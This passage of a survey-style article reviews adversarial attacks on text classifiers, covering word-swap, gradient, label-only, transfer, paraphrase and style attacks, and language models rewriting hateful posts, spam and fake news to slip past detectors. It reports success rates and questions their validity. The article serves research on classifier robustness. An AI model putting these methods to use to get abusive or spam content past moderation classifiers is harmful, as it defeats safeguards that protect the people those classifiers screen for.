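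But a word can fit the gap and have the opposite meaning. In "the food was good", BERT might well suggest "bad". BAE tries to remove such words with a sentence encoder. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) instead leave the original word visible when they use BERT to generate alternatives, because "I like the cat" and "I like the dog" are equally fluent when the animal is hidden. For sentiment classifiers, they also use a dictionary to remove known antonyms.

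BERT suggests words for every position in a single pass, and Li and colleagues run no sentence encoder during the search. On IMDB, their attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries and 4.4% of the words changed. It lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, with fewer than half the queries, and took 16 seconds per review compared with TextFooler's 42.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found the opposite when BAE only replaced words. It left BERT's accuracy on MR at 44.1%, while TextFooler left it at 30.7%. They suggest that a BERT classifier resists words from BERT because the two models started with the same parameters. Li and colleagues also used BERT to attack BERT, and their results count against that explanation. A more likely reason is that BAE's filters are stricter. BAE became stronger when it could also insert words, as in "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant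 delights and surprises". When it could choose between replacing and inserting, it reduced the accuracy on MR to 20.3%.

With any of these sources, an attack that treats each word separately can break up fixed phrases. In *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, Yang, Liu and colleagues give "Fresh York" for "New York" and "tall school" for "high school" as examples. Their attack first looks for substitutes for word pairs. It finds "elementary school" for "primary school", but it also replaces "machine learning" with "data mining", which is a different field.

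Word-swap attacks often choose poor substitutes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

### Searching without a fixed order

TextFooler goes down its list once and keeps each swap it makes. Yang and colleagues note that changing the three highest-ranked words may fail where changing just the first and third would succeed, because the effect of one swap depends on the others. Their search therefore tests each candidate single-word change first. If none works, it keeps the best one, tries it with a change to each other word, and continues adding words this way.

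A genetic algorithm works without a ranking, on a whole population of edited texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, run theirs as follows:

1. Make 60 versions of the text, each with one word changed. The algorithm picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It takes up to eight neighbours, keeps the four that a language model finds most plausible in context, and uses the one that raises the wrong label's score the most.
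2. Score all the versions, and stop if the classifier gives one of them the wrong label.
3. Otherwise, keep the best version and fill the other places with "children". Each child has two parents, and the algorithm is more likely to pick parents that came closer to fooling the classifier.
4. Take each word of the child from one parent or the other at random, then change one more word as in step 1.
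5. Repeat for up to 20 rounds.

For example, the parents "A quaint story with a superb cast" and "A charming tale with a sumptuous cast" could produce "A quaint tale with a superb cast". The child combines two edits that the algorithm found separately.

Against an older type of network on IMDB, the genetic algorithm succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. In one success, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times in a negative review and made two milder swaps, and the classifier labeled the result positive. When Alzantot and colleagues changed one randomly chosen word after another, without a population, the success rate was 52%. That is a weak comparison, because the simpler search didn't rank the words by importance.

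Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. It also keeps 60 versions of the text, but it revises them instead of combining parents to produce children. The method records the best form each version has had and the best form found overall. In every round, a version may receive words from its own best form and from the overall best. Copying from its own best is more likely at the start, which spreads the search out, and copying from the overall best is more likely at the end. A version may also get a random new swap, but the chance of this falls as more of the original words are changed, and reaches zero when half have changed.

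Zang and colleagues combined three sources of substitute words with three search methods, including the greedy search from PWWS. The table gives success rates against BERT on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews.

| Substitutes | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and a language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% (?) |
| WordNet | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Sememes | 74.8% | 74.4% (?) | 91.2% |

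The question marks are for two combinations whose published results are identical on all three datasets and both target models, so at least one set is probably a copying error. In the other results, both the search method and the source of substitute words affect the success rate. With WordNet synonyms, the particle swarm's success rate was 16 points higher than the greedy search's. Replacing WordNet synonyms with sememes raised the particle swarm's rate by another 10 points.

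Part of the sememes' advantage may come from allowing more substitutes. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on the embeddings, the genetic search's success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but more of the edits changed the sentiment for human readers. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) therefore compares searches that have either the same set of possible edits or the same number of queries to the model.

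### The evolutionary attack of June 2026

Singh and colleagues returned to the genetic algorithm in June 2026. Their attack picks words at random instead of ranking them as TextFooler does, so that it doesn't get stuck on an early choice. To replace a word, it uses up to four words on either side to estimate an embedding for the gap, finds the words closest to that embedding, and chooses the one that moves the classifier's score furthest. By this description, the original word doesn't influence the suggestions, although many of the published examples, such as "mister" for "mr", are close synonyms.

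They compared it with the version of BAE that TextAttack provides and with A2T, an attack from 2021 that ranks words by the model's gradients. These are the results against BERT:

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (84.2% before) | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| | Genetic | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| AG News (95.1% before) | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
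| | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| | Genetic | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

The new attack again did the most damage by changing the most words, and it used the most queries. Singh and colleagues didn't compare it with TextFooler, whose 2019 results look stronger. On MR, TextFooler succeeded on 87% of the texts with 16.7% of the words changed, and the new attack succeeded on 77% with 20.7% changed. On AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 87% and the new attack on 23%, though TextFooler changed nearly twice as many words. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different copies of BERT and different filters, but it provides no evidence that evolutionary search works better than a simple ranking.

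This genetic algorithm uses surprisingly few queries. The older genetic algorithm needed over 3,000 per text when Morris and colleagues ran it with TextFooler's constraints. A smaller population may be part of the reason, though Singh and colleagues describe a population of 60 but list 20 in their settings.

The published examples contain familiar errors. The genetic attack turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking into "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece". It also changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", even though "the" is a stop word it should have left alone. BAE replaced "tears" with "greed", and "mr" with "love" in front of a director's surname. A2T changed the day of a US Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday. Singh and colleagues also saw attacks replace Melbourne with other Australian cities, and suggest that future attacks detect names and leave them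 unchanged.

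## How much must the attacker know about the model?

The TextFooler attack needs the target model's confidence scores. An attacker with full access to the model can instead use its gradients to estimate the effect of thousands of word swaps at once. An attacker who can't see the scores must rely on the predicted labels, or on a substitute model that may not make the same mistakes as the target.

### Gradients: estimating every swap at once

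Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. A common choice is J = −log F_Y(X), where F_Y(X) is the correct label's score and log is the natural logarithm. A score of 0.96 gives a loss of 0.04, and with two labels the classifier's answer becomes wrong once the loss passes 0.69. Training uses gradients to lower the loss, and a white-box attacker can use them to find edits that raise it.

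Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, turned this into an estimate for swapping one token for another. Write e_a for the embedding of the current token a, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. If the embedding changes by a small amount d, then

J(e_a + d) ≈ J(e_a) + g · d

Replacing token a with token b changes the embedding by exactly e_b − e_a, so

change in loss ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

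One forward pass through the network gives the model's answer, and one backward pass gives the gradient g for every position in the text. The attacker can then use multiplication to estimate how each swap would affect the output. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single swaps, and without gradients each would need its own forward pass.

Consider again the invented review "A charming story with a superb cast", which the classifier labels positive with a score of 0.96. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, "superb" is at (1, 1), and g = (0.2, 0.6).

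| Replacement | Embedding | e_b − e_a | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fantastic | (1.05, 0.95) | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| wondrous | (1.15, 1.10) | (0.15, 0.10) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| sumptuous | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| stately | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | +1.20 | 0.00 |

The last column assumes that the loss changes by 0.2d₁ + 0.6d₂ − 0.3d₂². The gradient captures the first two terms but leaves out the third, which hardly matters for a near neighbour like "wondrous" but cancels the whole predicted effect of "stately". An attacker who trusted the estimate would pick "stately" and expect the label to change, but the score would stay at 0.96. A smaller step in the same direction would raise the loss, but there may be no word at that point.

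The estimates for two swaps can't simply be added together, because each assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after every swap. They also use a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts instead of only the best one.

The main target was a classifier that reads AG News stories letter by letter. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, as long as no change produced another known word. It succeeded on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "world" (57%) to "science and technology" (95%).

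Swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be a close neighbour of the original word with the same part of speech, and they left stop words alone. With one or two swaps, they fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The low rate is probably due more to these limits than to any weakness in the gradients, since few candidate words meet them. One of the 41 was a negative review that called "Enigma" a good "name for a movie this deliberately obtuse". Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label it positive.

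### Optimising over mixtures of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to take small steps after all. For each position in the text, their attack stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary, starting with most of the weight on the original token. The classifier receives the average embedding, weighted by these probabilities:

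e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

If "superb" has a probability of 0.9 and "sumptuous" 0.1, the weighted average of their embeddings is (1, 1.1). No word has that embedding, but the attacker can now change the probabilities by any amount, so the gradient stays reliable.

The risk is that the attack finds a mixture that fools the classifier although no actual text near it does. To reduce this risk, Guo and colleagues add random noise to the probabilities at each step and sharpen the result, so that the classifier mostly receives mixtures close to a single token. (The technique is called Gumbel-softmax.) They minimise the sum of three terms:

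margin loss + λ₁ × (how improbable a language model finds the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

The margin loss reaches zero when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a set margin. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 actual texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong.

This reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, in about 20 seconds per text. In the same comparison, TextFooler reduced it to 12.6% and 13.6%. The second and third terms discourage bad edits but can't forbid them. In a story about growing PC sales, the attack changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers", which changed the label from science to business but also made the sentence wrong. The method also can't insert or delete tokens.

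### Labels only: starting from the wrong side

If the classifier returns scores, an attacker without gradients can still measure each word's importance with one query per word. But *TextDecepter* (2020), an early label-only attack, points out that operators can easily hide the scores. An attacker who sees only the label can tell that deleting "superb" from the example review changes the label and that deleting "charming", "cast" or "story" doesn't, but not that "charming" matters 25 times as much as "story". If no single deletion changes the label, as can happen in a longer review, all the words look equally unimportant.

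Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, avoid this problem by starting with a text that already fools the classifier:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes. If it hasn't changed when the allowance of edits runs out, the attack fails.
2. Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong.
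3. Restore those words one after another, beginning with the one that brings the text closest in meaning to the original, and stop before the label changes back.
4. Improve the result with a genetic algorithm that looks for greater similarity to the original and discards any version that the classifier labels correctly.

For example, random swaps might produce "A quaint tale with a sumptuous cast", which the classifier labels negative. Putting back "charming" makes the label positive again, so "quaint" has to stay. If the label stays negative after both "story" and "superb" are put back, the result is "A quaint story with a superb cast", which has one edit fewer than TextFooler made using the scores.

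The attack replaces the missing confidence scores with a similarity score, which the attacker can calculate without querying the target. The attacker needs to query the target only to check whether a text still fools it.

*LBA*, from July 2026, starts in the same way but spends its queries more carefully. It repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words and rates the resulting text x:

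π(x) = A(x) × Q(x)

Q combines similarity, the number of words changed, grammar and fluency, all of which the attacker can compute without querying the classifier. A is higher if texts that fooled the classifier often had an edit at the newly changed position, so the attack builds a rough ranking of important positions from past labels. It compares the new rating with the current text's to decide whether to query the classifier with the proposal. Sometimes it accepts a proposal with a worse rating, which helps it get out of a dead end.

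The paper compares LBA with four other label-only attacks, including the one by Maheshwary and colleagues. All five use the same random start, so they have the same success rate but differ in the quality of their edits. With 100 queries per text, they fooled BERT on 93.6% of MR sentences. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed 27.2% of the words, compared with 12.4% for LBA. On IMDB, with 400 queries per text, the success rate was 87.3%, and Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed 22.9% of the words, compared with 4.2% for LBA. The success rate on MR is probably too high, because ten volunteers who labelled a sample of LBA's edited sentences gave the original label only 70.4% of the time.

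### Working outwards from the original

Liang and colleagues argue that starting from a heavily edited text wastes queries. PivotAttack, which they published in March 2026, starts from the original and looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the label in place. For a set of words S, it estimates

p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when S is kept and other words change at random

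The attack adds one word at a time to a set S until p_S passes a threshold. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone is not enough, but "great" and "character" together are. Each estimate needs many queries, so the attack treats the choice of set as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. It gives more queries to the sets that are still hard to tell apart. Then it replaces the pivot words with near neighbours. If random changes almost never affect the label, it stops early to save queries.

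This reasoning has a gap, because a set of words may be enough to keep the label without being necessary for it. Other words could support the same label. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot set at random, the success rate against an older type of network fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, which suggests that the pivot set helps only moderately.

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) combines existing label-only attacks instead of introducing a new one. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so OASIS runs three in sequence, each starting again from the original text. The three share a limit of 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence once, using 100 MR sentences and a local copy of BERT, and used it against every other target. They chose it with a genetic algorithm because they considered testing every sequence impractical. But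 seven attacks give only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three, and their settings allow the algorithm up to 330 evaluations, so they could have tested every sequence within the same limit.

OASIS often gains little over the best of its seven component attacks. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 fine-tuned (trained further) for the task, OASIS succeeded on 64.2% of Yelp reviews, and the best component attack succeeded on 61.3%. On AG News, the figures were 41.2% and 40.4%. The quality limits also let some broken sentences through. One accepted text begins "coldly are now two signs that".

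These are some of the three attacks' results:

| Attack | Queries allowed | Target model | Dataset | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 100 | BERT | MR | 47.5% | 5.9% |
| | 100 | BERT | Yelp | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| | 100 | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | MR | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| | 100 | Gemma 3, not fine-tuned | MR | 62.2% | 4.8% |
| LBA | 100 | BERT | MR | 93.6% | 12.4% |
| | 400 | BERT | Yelp | 99.4% | 7.3% |
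| OASIS | 1,000 | DistilBERT | Yelp | 75.1% | 4.0% |
| | 1,000 | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yelp | 64.2% | 4.7% |

The PivotAttack and LBA papers set different limits on how much an attack could change the text, which could explain most of why LBA seems twice as effective as PivotAttack on MR. Both papers include a test of Maheshwary and colleagues' attack against BERT on MR with 100 queries. The attack succeeded 36.6% of the time and changed 5.3% of the words in Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack paper, but it succeeded 93.6% of the time and changed 27.2% of the words in the LBA paper.

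The number of queries the attacker can make also matters a lot, especially for long texts. In Liang and colleagues' test, TextHoaxer, an older label-only attack, fooled DistilBERT on 7.0% of Yelp reviews with 100 queries. In Chen and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 63.8% with 1,000 queries. The second test may also have allowed more edits, since the attack changed 4.1% of words on average, compared with 2.1% in the first.

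### Borrowing another model's mistakes

A transfer attack can use the substitute model's scores or gradients freely, but TextFooler's examples transfer poorly. Jin and colleagues tested IMDB reviews edited to fool one model on two others. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews edited to fool a convolutional network, compared with 90.9% of unedited reviews and 13.6% when TextFooler attacked BERT directly. Reviews edited to fool BERT transferred slightly better, and the convolutional network classified 84.1% of them correctly. One likely reason for the poor transfer is that TextFooler stops editing as soon as the label changes, so its texts are often only just across the first model's decision boundary.

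To find out what makes examples transfer, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 models. They first trained each model twice from different random starting points and measured how often examples made against one copy fooled the other. Then they changed one feature of the substitute at a time. With PWWS as the attack on AG News, the transfer rate fell by this much:

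| What differs between substitute and target | Fall in transfer rate |
|---|---|
| How the model cuts text into tokens | 28.6 points |
| Type of network | 19.7 points |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points |

A genetic attack produced the same order, but with drops of only 1.3 to 3.0 points. Adversarial examples also transferred better from the BERT family to convolutional networks (fooling them 34.8% of the time) than in the other direction (16.9%).

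Yuan and colleagues got better results by attacking several substitute models at once and averaging their scores. They used these attacks to derive general replacement rules that can be applied to a new text without a search. Changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" in a story about tax cuts made all 63 models misclassify it.

*SEP-Attack*, from May 2026, also uses several substitutes. To attack BERT, it combines two of BERT's relatives with two older networks and proceeds as follows:

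1. Choose four different ways of weighting the substitutes' scores, because nobody knows which substitute most resembles the target.
2. For each weighting, replace words until about 20% of the text has changed, then restore the least useful edits until at most 15% remains changed. Repeat this ten times.
3. Take each of the 40 resulting texts, swap a few of its edited words for other synonyms, and check whether the substitutes are still fooled. A text that works only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer.
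4. Submit the ten best texts to the target. The attack counts as a success if any of them works.

The attack fooled BERT on 58.8% of AG News stories, 70.2% of MR sentences and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. In tests with 100 Yelp reviews on two commercial sentiment services, it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud. The best rival attack on Google's service succeeded 37.1% of the time, using up to 100 queries per text.

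Strictly speaking, the attack in these results needs queries, because the attacker gets ten attempts and has to see the model's labels to know whether one of them worked. The 15% limit also allows many changes in long texts, about 32 words in an average IMDB review. The selection in step 3 raised the success rate on AG News only from 58.4% to 58.8%.

Guo and colleagues had combined substitute models and labels in a similar way in 2021. They optimised their token probabilities on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 texts per original, drawn from these probabilities, to BERT, without needing its scores. This cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, compared with 357 for TextFooler.

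### What a public interface gives away

Many public classifiers return only a label, charge for queries and limit how many a user can send. *LBA* adds that sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. The attack that best fits these conditions is a label-only one with a budget of perhaps 10 to 100 queries per text, helped by substitute models. If an interface allows 1,000 queries a day, SEP-Attack could try 100 texts and PivotAttack ten, while OASIS might use all 1,000 on one text.

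Some attackers get more or less information than usual. Google's Perspective service, which rated comments for toxicity, returned a score, so score-based attacks were realistic. A company that uses a freely downloadable classifier unchanged gives attackers white-box access, whatever its interface returns, because they can download the same model and search for edits on their own computers. Someone who posts to a forum may learn only whether the post stays up, and could lose the account after a few failures. They also have much less reason than a spammer to send thousands of queries for one text.

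## How does rewriting a whole sentence fool a classifier?

An attacker who rewrites a whole sentence can change its word order, grammar, voice and style as well as individual words. This gives the attacker more ways to cause a mistake, but the rewrite may lose the content that made the original label correct.

### One sentence, three rewrites

Here are three ways to rewrite an invented line from a review, "A superb cast lifts this charming story":

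| Change | Rewritten line |
|---|---|
| Word order and syntax | What lifts this charming story is its superb cast. |
| Voice | This charming story is lifted by a superb cast. |
| Style (biblical) | Lo, a goodly company of players hath raised up this pleasant tale. |

A naive Bayes classifier ignores word order, so it would score the versions with new syntax or voice almost the same as the original. BERT uses word order, so its answer could change. The biblical version replaces nearly every word and is slightly less enthusiastic, because "pleasant" is weaker praise than "charming".

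A cap on the share of words changed doesn't work for rewrites. The passive version differs from the original in all seven word positions but means the same thing, while changing just one word to get "A superb cast sinks this charming story" reverses the meaning. Attackers who rewrite sentences therefore have to judge similarity another way, such as with a sentence encoder or a language model.

Nobody can list all the possible rewrites of a sentence. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁸⁹ strings of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, and no program can reliably pick out the ones that keep the original meaning. An attack can only try a small sample, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no rewrite would fool the classifier.

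### Paraphrasing to a chosen syntax

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to paraphrase a sentence into a chosen grammatical form. Their training data came from a large collection of Czech sentences with English translations. A program had translated the Czech sentences into English a second time, and matching the two translations gave more than 50 million pairs of English sentences with roughly the same meaning. The researchers labeled the grammar of each sentence with a parser, a program that works out how words group into phrases. The network learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the desired grammatical form.

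The attacker specifies only a template, the top two levels of the grammatical structure. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network fills in the rest of the structure. Using a template consisting of a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the system changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier had labelled the original correctly but mislabelled the paraphrase.

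The attack tries ten templates, picked at random from the 20 most common. It discards paraphrases that share too little wording with the original or score too low on similarity, then submits the rest to the classifier. It doesn't use the classifier's answers to guide the rewriting.

The target was an older type of network that classified film reviews with 83.1% accuracy. At least one paraphrase fooled it on 41.8% of the sentences. Ordinary back-translation, from English to Czech and back, mostly changed words and kept the syntax, and it fooled the network on 20.2%.

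Iyyer and colleagues then asked crowd workers to label 100 successful examples from each method. The workers gave the original label to 77.1% of the syntactic paraphrases and 68.1% of the back-translations. If those samples are typical, the success rates fall to about 32% and 14% when only examples that keep their original label count.

Some paraphrases failed because the template could not fit part of the sentence. The paraphrase of a review that began "moody, heartbreaking" dropped both words and referred to the film as "he". In another test, the speaker asked for water and promised to try to explain, but the paraphrase kept only the request.

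### Rules from back-translation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also used back-translation, through Portuguese and French, but they looked for edits that work on many texts. They score a paraphrase x′ of a sentence x as follows:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability that translating x into the other languages and back produces x′. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share this probability, so each one scores low. Dividing by the probability that x comes back unchanged corrects for this. Ribeiro and colleagues used human ratings to set the threshold for this ratio at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can count as equivalent even if it is 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence.

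The method turns successful paraphrases into search-and-replace rules:

1. Find the shortest stretch of words that differs between the original and the paraphrase.
2. Write several rules for that change, some with a neighbouring word included and some with a part of speech in place of a particular word.
3. Discard any rule that keeps the meaning less than 90% of the time, according to the score.
4. Choose a small set of rules that together cause as many errors as possible, avoiding rules that fool the classifier on the same texts.
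5. Ask a person to reject any rule that changes the meaning.

The simple sentiment classifier in their test got 22.1% of sentences wrong before any attack. Changing "is" to "was" reversed 4% of its correct answers, and changing "movie" to "film" reversed 2%. Another rule replaces a subject with "It", so "The dialog is atrocious" becomes "It is atrocious". The sentiment stays the same, but the reader no longer knows what was atrocious.

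In a study with 26 people who had taken graduate courses in the field, the rules each person accepted reversed an average of 10.9% of the correct answers, compared with 3.3% for the rules participants wrote themselves. The 10.9% is inflated less by changes in meaning than Iyyer and colleagues' 41.8%, because people had already removed the rules they considered unfaithful. But they judged whole rules, and a rule that usually keeps the meaning can still change it in some sentences.

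Ribeiro and colleagues also tested paraphrases of individual sentences. The program's best-scoring paraphrase fooled the sentiment classifier and kept the original meaning, according to human judges, in 26% of comparisons. When people chose from the program's top five, the success rate rose to 33%. People who wrote their own paraphrases, with up to ten attempts, succeeded 25% of the time.

The human paraphrases changed the original sentences much more than the program's did, by an average of 43.3 character edits compared with 9.0. For example, one person changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". A strict limit on the number of edits would have excluded many of the human paraphrases, including good ones.

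### Changing the style

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. They used an existing system in which one language model paraphrases text into a plain style, and a separate model for each target style learns to turn plain text back into that style.

The attack submits the rewrites to the classifier one by one. If none of the five styles works, it generates new versions, up to a limit of 50 queries. If several rewrites succeed, it keeps the one most similar to the original. It needs only the classifier's labels, but it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later rewrites.

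Qi and colleagues compared it with Iyyer and colleagues' syntactic paraphrases, under the same query limit. These are the success rates:

| Dataset | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Style | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| | Syntax | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Hate speech | Style | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| | Syntax | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| AG News (topics) | Style | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
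| | Syntax | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |

Three annotators judged 200 successful examples from each attack on film reviews. By majority vote, only 49.5% of the style rewrites and 43% of the syntactic paraphrases kept the original sentiment. Applying these shares to the results for BERT would reduce the success rate from 91.5% to about 45% for style rewrites and from 52.8% to about 23% for syntactic paraphrases. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, a 2022 paper, also suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label.

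A rewrite can also keep the sentiment but lose other content. One review called a film an eye-opener for people unfamiliar with "hell houses". The tweet version, which fooled the classifier, is still positive but refers to the "theatrical phenomenon of hell" instead.

Qi and colleagues suspect that hate speech was the hardest to attack because abusive words strongly influence the classifier and are difficult to remove by paraphrasing. They checked validity only for film reviews, to save money. If half the hate speech rewrites were also invalid, the success rate against BERT would be about 25%. The true share of invalid rewrites could be higher or lower, since a rewrite that loses the abusive word may no longer be hateful.

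### Why better classifiers make attacks look less valid

People accepted 77.1% of the syntactic paraphrases in Iyyer and colleagues' study but only 43% in Qi and colleagues'. The two teams used different questions, settings and query limits, which could explain much of the gap. The classifier's accuracy may matter too.

Suppose an attack rewrites 100 positive reviews, and ten of the rewrites become negative. A classifier that labels 80% of the rewrites correctly will mislabel 18 of the 90 positive ones as negative and correctly label eight of the ten negative ones. All 26 count as successes for the attack, but only the 18 mislabeled rewrites, or 69%, are valid.

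On the same rewrites, a classifier that is right 95% of the time makes an average of 4.5 mistakes on reviews that kept their label and correctly gives the new label to 9.5 of those that changed. Only 32% of the apparent successes are then valid. Submitting many rewrites of each text also makes invalid successes more likely, because each attempt is another chance to really change the label. Qi and colleagues attacked a more accurate classifier than Iyyer and colleagues did, and allowed up to 50 attempts rather than ten.

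### Language models as attackers

Large language models write more fluently than these earlier systems, but researchers first used them for smaller edits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, kept the two steps of a synonym attack and used a language model only to suggest substitute words. Their attack succeeded against BERT on 25.5% of MR sentences, 53.7% of IMDB reviews and 42.3% of Yelp reviews. Under the same constraints, TextFooler succeeded on 31.4%, 76.0% and 66.2%.

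The language model's edits were more natural, however. Two evaluators gave the correct label to 89.1% of its successful examples, almost as often as for unedited texts (90.2%), but to only 78.3% of TextFooler's. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of the language model's examples and 56.5% of TextFooler's. Even after adjusting for how often the evaluators gave the correct label, TextFooler finds more working examples on all three datasets, but readers are much more likely to notice that the text was altered.

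In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), language models repeatedly edited hateful posts to get them past a classifier, mostly with small changes, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused. Models may refuse less often when they are simply asked to paraphrase. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) reports only 232 direct refusals among 70,041 paraphrases of sentences containing sensitive language.

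Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, let language models rewrite the whole text in a loop:

1. Check that the target model labels the original text correctly.
2. Ask a language model which features of the text probably led to that label.
3. Have a second model plan how to change those features, and a third write a new version.
4. Have another model score the new version's similarity to the original, and submit it to the target.
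5. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, revise the plan and try again, for up to eight rounds of feedback.

This is a label-only attack, but unlike the style attack, it uses each failure to decide what to change next. It cost about seven cents per text with GPT-4o. A simpler version, in which one model follows fixed instructions, cost 1.5 cents.

The targets were language models instructed to act as classifiers. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the full loop succeeded on 96.8% of hateful or offensive posts, 75.0% of toxic comments and 51.5% of spam text messages. Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful rewrites on classifiers that had not been used in the attack. All of the rewritten hateful posts fooled an older hate speech classifier, and 68.5% of the rewritten toxic comments fooled a BERT classifier.

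### When the rewrite removes the offence

A 100% transfer rate is suspicious because TextFooler's examples transfer so poorly. If a rewrite has removed the hate from a post, any good classifier will correctly label it as not hateful, and each correct label will count as a successful attack.

Sultana and colleagues found signs of this when they inspected their examples. Rewritten posts and comments seemed less aggressive, and whether they were offensive often depended on the context. The attacking models also avoided slang, which toxicity classifiers react to strongly even in harmless sentences. The attack therefore got a still-hateful post past the classifier at most 96.8% of the time.

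The other tasks had similar problems. Rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. A spammer could put the real ones back, but would then need to test the message again, since the classifier may detect a suspicious link. Some rewrites of fake news placed the claim in a fictional scenario, where it may no longer be a false statement about the world. The language model that checked similarity still gave these rewrites high scores.

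Studies of detoxification, which rewrites offensive posts to make them acceptable, show why a similarity check can miss the loss of offence. In *AraDetox* (2026), GPT and Gemini models rewrote offensive Arabic posts. Human raters found that the rewrites removed the offence effectively and that 86% to 93% of them kept the meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which builds a similar dataset from hate speech, treats two texts as having the same meaning if their sentence vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.70. The best rewrites from both studies would count as successes in an evasion attack that used the same checks, even though they are no longer offensive.

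Human raters therefore have to judge whether the new text is still hateful, not just whether it means roughly the same. This may also explain why hate speech was the hardest of Qi and colleagues' three tasks but the easiest for Sultana and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o. A style transfer system may leave an abusive word in place, while a language model can avoid the word and soften the post. The two studies used different targets and datasets, so this is only a possible explanation.

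Some rewrites probably do fool the classifier while keeping the original meaning. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors struggle with hate speech written by newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary. Hateful content in unfamiliar wording can therefore get past a detector even when it is no milder.

### A label that rewriting can't remove

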